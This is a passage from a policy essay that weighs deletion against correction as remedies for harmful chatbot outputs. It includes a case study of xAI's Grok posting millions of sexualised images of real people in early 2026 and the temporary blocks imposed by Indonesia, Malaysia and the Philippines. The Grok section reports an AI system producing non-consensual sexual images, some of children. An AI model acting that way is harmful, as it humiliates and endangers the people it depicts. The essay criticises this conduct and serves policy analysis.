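Deletion is most clearly the better remedy for sexual images made without consent. Each new viewer adds to the victim's humiliation, so removing an image is worthwhile even after 80,000 people have seen it. The main difficulty is that people can repost copies. A platform can block these by checking uploads against a digital fingerprint of the known image, though heavy editing may defeat the match. In September 2026, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

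Removal is also the better remedy for private data, where even a follow-up message could do damage. If a chatbot has given 50 people a woman's home address, writing to all 50 would remind them that they have it. The company should delete the address where it can, stop the chatbot from repeating it, and warn the woman.

The average value of *l* can be misleading for dangerous instructions. Suppose 1,000 people would have come across a recipe for a poison, and ten of them want to hurt someone. If 50 people still find the recipe after its deletion, *l* is only 0.05, but those 50 may include eight of the ten, because they searched hardest. Blocking a model from producing the recipe is more useful than deleting it later. Deletion may still delay someone who is acting on impulse.

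Deletion is the better remedy for urgent medical and safety errors. A correction does help people who read it in time, but it leaves too much of the false belief in place. In the example, correction leaves 9,200 units of harm among later viewers, while deletion leaves 4,000. If an output gives a lethal dose for a child, the host should take it down at once and message the earlier viewers the same day, rather than leave it up with a notice that parents might not read.

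Deleting or blocking an answer can also be dangerous. A parent whose child has swallowed something needs an answer, and a filter that blocks every question about the substance would withhold good advice along with bad. Replacing the wrong dose with the right one, or with a poison centre's phone number, is better than adding a correction notice or giving no answer.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

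In late December 2025, X users began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. In nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images, and The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children therefore rests on only about 100 images in the sample, but even half that rate would be appalling.

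The tool was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute, too many to remove one by one. According to Marketing-Interactive, Malaysia's communications regulator complained that X was relying on users to report images and had failed to deal with the risks in the tool's design. Users can report an image only after they have seen it. Three countries decided to block the tool instead.

| Country | Blocked Grok | Restored access | What came first |
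|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, conditionally | A written commitment from X to improve the service and prevent abuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Confirmation that X had added safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | A technical assessment and promises from xAI |

*Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. All three governments that blocked it treated the blocks as temporary. In The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), an Indonesian official called the company's commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". Malaysia restored access two days after its regulator met the company, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access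 to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026).

The Philippines obtained the most specific promises from xAI. Mitra (2026) reports in *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* that the company agreed to remove the image features that made deepfakes possible and to exclude pornographic content. Several government agencies took part in the review that led the Philippines to lift its ban on Grok, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

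Blocking was the right kind of remedy here because a correction would have been useless. But people lost access to a whole chatbot because of one feature, while users in other countries could still make images of Indonesian or Malaysian women. Blocking Grok also didn't by itself remove the pictures already posted on X. In *Grok*, a commentary from Singapore that largely approves of the bans, Trajano (2026) warns that countries acting alone could push harmful content into less regulated places or lead users to get round the restrictions.

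The blocks may have worked better as pressure on X, which restricted the feature on 14 January, four days after Indonesia acted. But regulators and victims elsewhere were also protesting, so we can't tell how much the blocks contributed. Even after the restriction, Grok's separate app reportedly kept producing undressed images of people, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available.

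Banning the feature would have been fairer to ordinary users than banning the chatbot. The EU took this approach with its ban on AI "nudification" tools, which came into effect in early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced those it already had. Experience in South-East Asia suggests that enforcement is the harder part, since governments there restored access within weeks and the problem continued despite the promises made.

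### The case against deletion

Deletion destroys evidence that a person suing over a false accusation needs to prove what the chatbot wrote. The doctors who treated the bromide patient never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody can say what went wrong. A company that could delete false answers from users' histories could make this situation common, and would have a motive to do so.

A company can take down an output without destroying it. It could keep a sealed copy for courts and researchers, and leave a public note, as NISO recommends when a journal removes a paper. Archiving intimate images or home addresses would itself be a risk, so the company may have to keep only a digital fingerprint or a short description.

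Whoever removes a claim may also be wrong about it. Facebook spent months removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made before deciding that the question was open. A mistaken correction also does damage, as Han and colleagues showed, but readers can compare it with the original and the author can answer it. If a platform deletes 1,000 posts and is right about 95% of them, 50 accurate posts disappear, and readers have no way to notice.

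Appeals help if authors know about the removal and have the time and energy to appeal. A better safeguard is to limit removal to cases where the platform doesn't have to judge whether a claim is true. A platform can remove a home address or a sexual deepfake without settling any question of science or politics. It only has to know that the deepfake shows a real person who didn't consent. Medical errors are harder because someone must judge the medical claim, which is a reason to reserve removal for dangerous errors that experts can confirm quickly.

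The most serious objection to deletion is that a government that can remove falsehoods can also call its critics' claims false and remove them, leaving the public unable to check. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that correction orders don't restrict free speech, partly because the original statements stay up, so a power of deletion would need a different defence.

Defenders of removal can cite the EU's General Court, which reviewed the ban on RT in July 2022 and found it proportionate. Independent review, time limits and a public list of everything blocked would make abuse harder. But ISD found no definitive list of the web addresses covered by the EU's ban, which made the ban harder for outsiders to check and for internet providers to enforce.

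Even a lawful ban may reduce trust in a government. Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy in 2025 and told half of them about the ban on RT and Sputnik. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media about 0.09 standard deviations lower than the others did. The effect is small, significant only at the 10% level, and comes from reminding people about a three-year-old decision. It would be a poor reason to leave up something dangerous, though a government that blocked sites every week might lose more trust.

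The free speech objection to deletion is weaker when an AI company withdraws its own chatbot's answer, because this removes nobody's opinion and the company has no duty to keep publishing a mistake. The objection is somewhat stronger if a user has posted the answer with their own comments, or if a government orders the company to stop its chatbot from discussing a subject.

### Using both

Deletion and correction help different people, so using both often makes sense. In the worked example, adding deletion to correction reduces the remaining harm from 76,240 to 71,040. If surviving copies also carried a notice as effective as one on the original page, the remaining harm would fall to 68,880. The simulations of election misinformation also support combining measures. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues used modest versions of several together, including slowing some stories, removing a few, banning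 repeat offenders and encouraging users to share more carefully, the total number of posts fell by 53.3%.

Before deleting a false output, a company should save a record of it and of who received it, because deletion may destroy this information. It can then take the output down, put a notice in its place and write to the recipients. The notice should give the true answer without repeating anything private or dangerous.

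Deletion isn't always worth adding to a correction. If the error is harmless, or if people still disagree about whether it is an error, keeping the record open may be worth more than the 5,200 units of harm that deletion prevents in the example. Blocking a name is also a poor addition if it stops people from finding the correction.

When an AI system gives a false answer in a private chat, the company should leave the answer in place and attach a correction. Only the user can see it, so deleting it would protect almost nobody and take away the user's record. The company should also stop the model from giving the same false answer to anyone who asks later.
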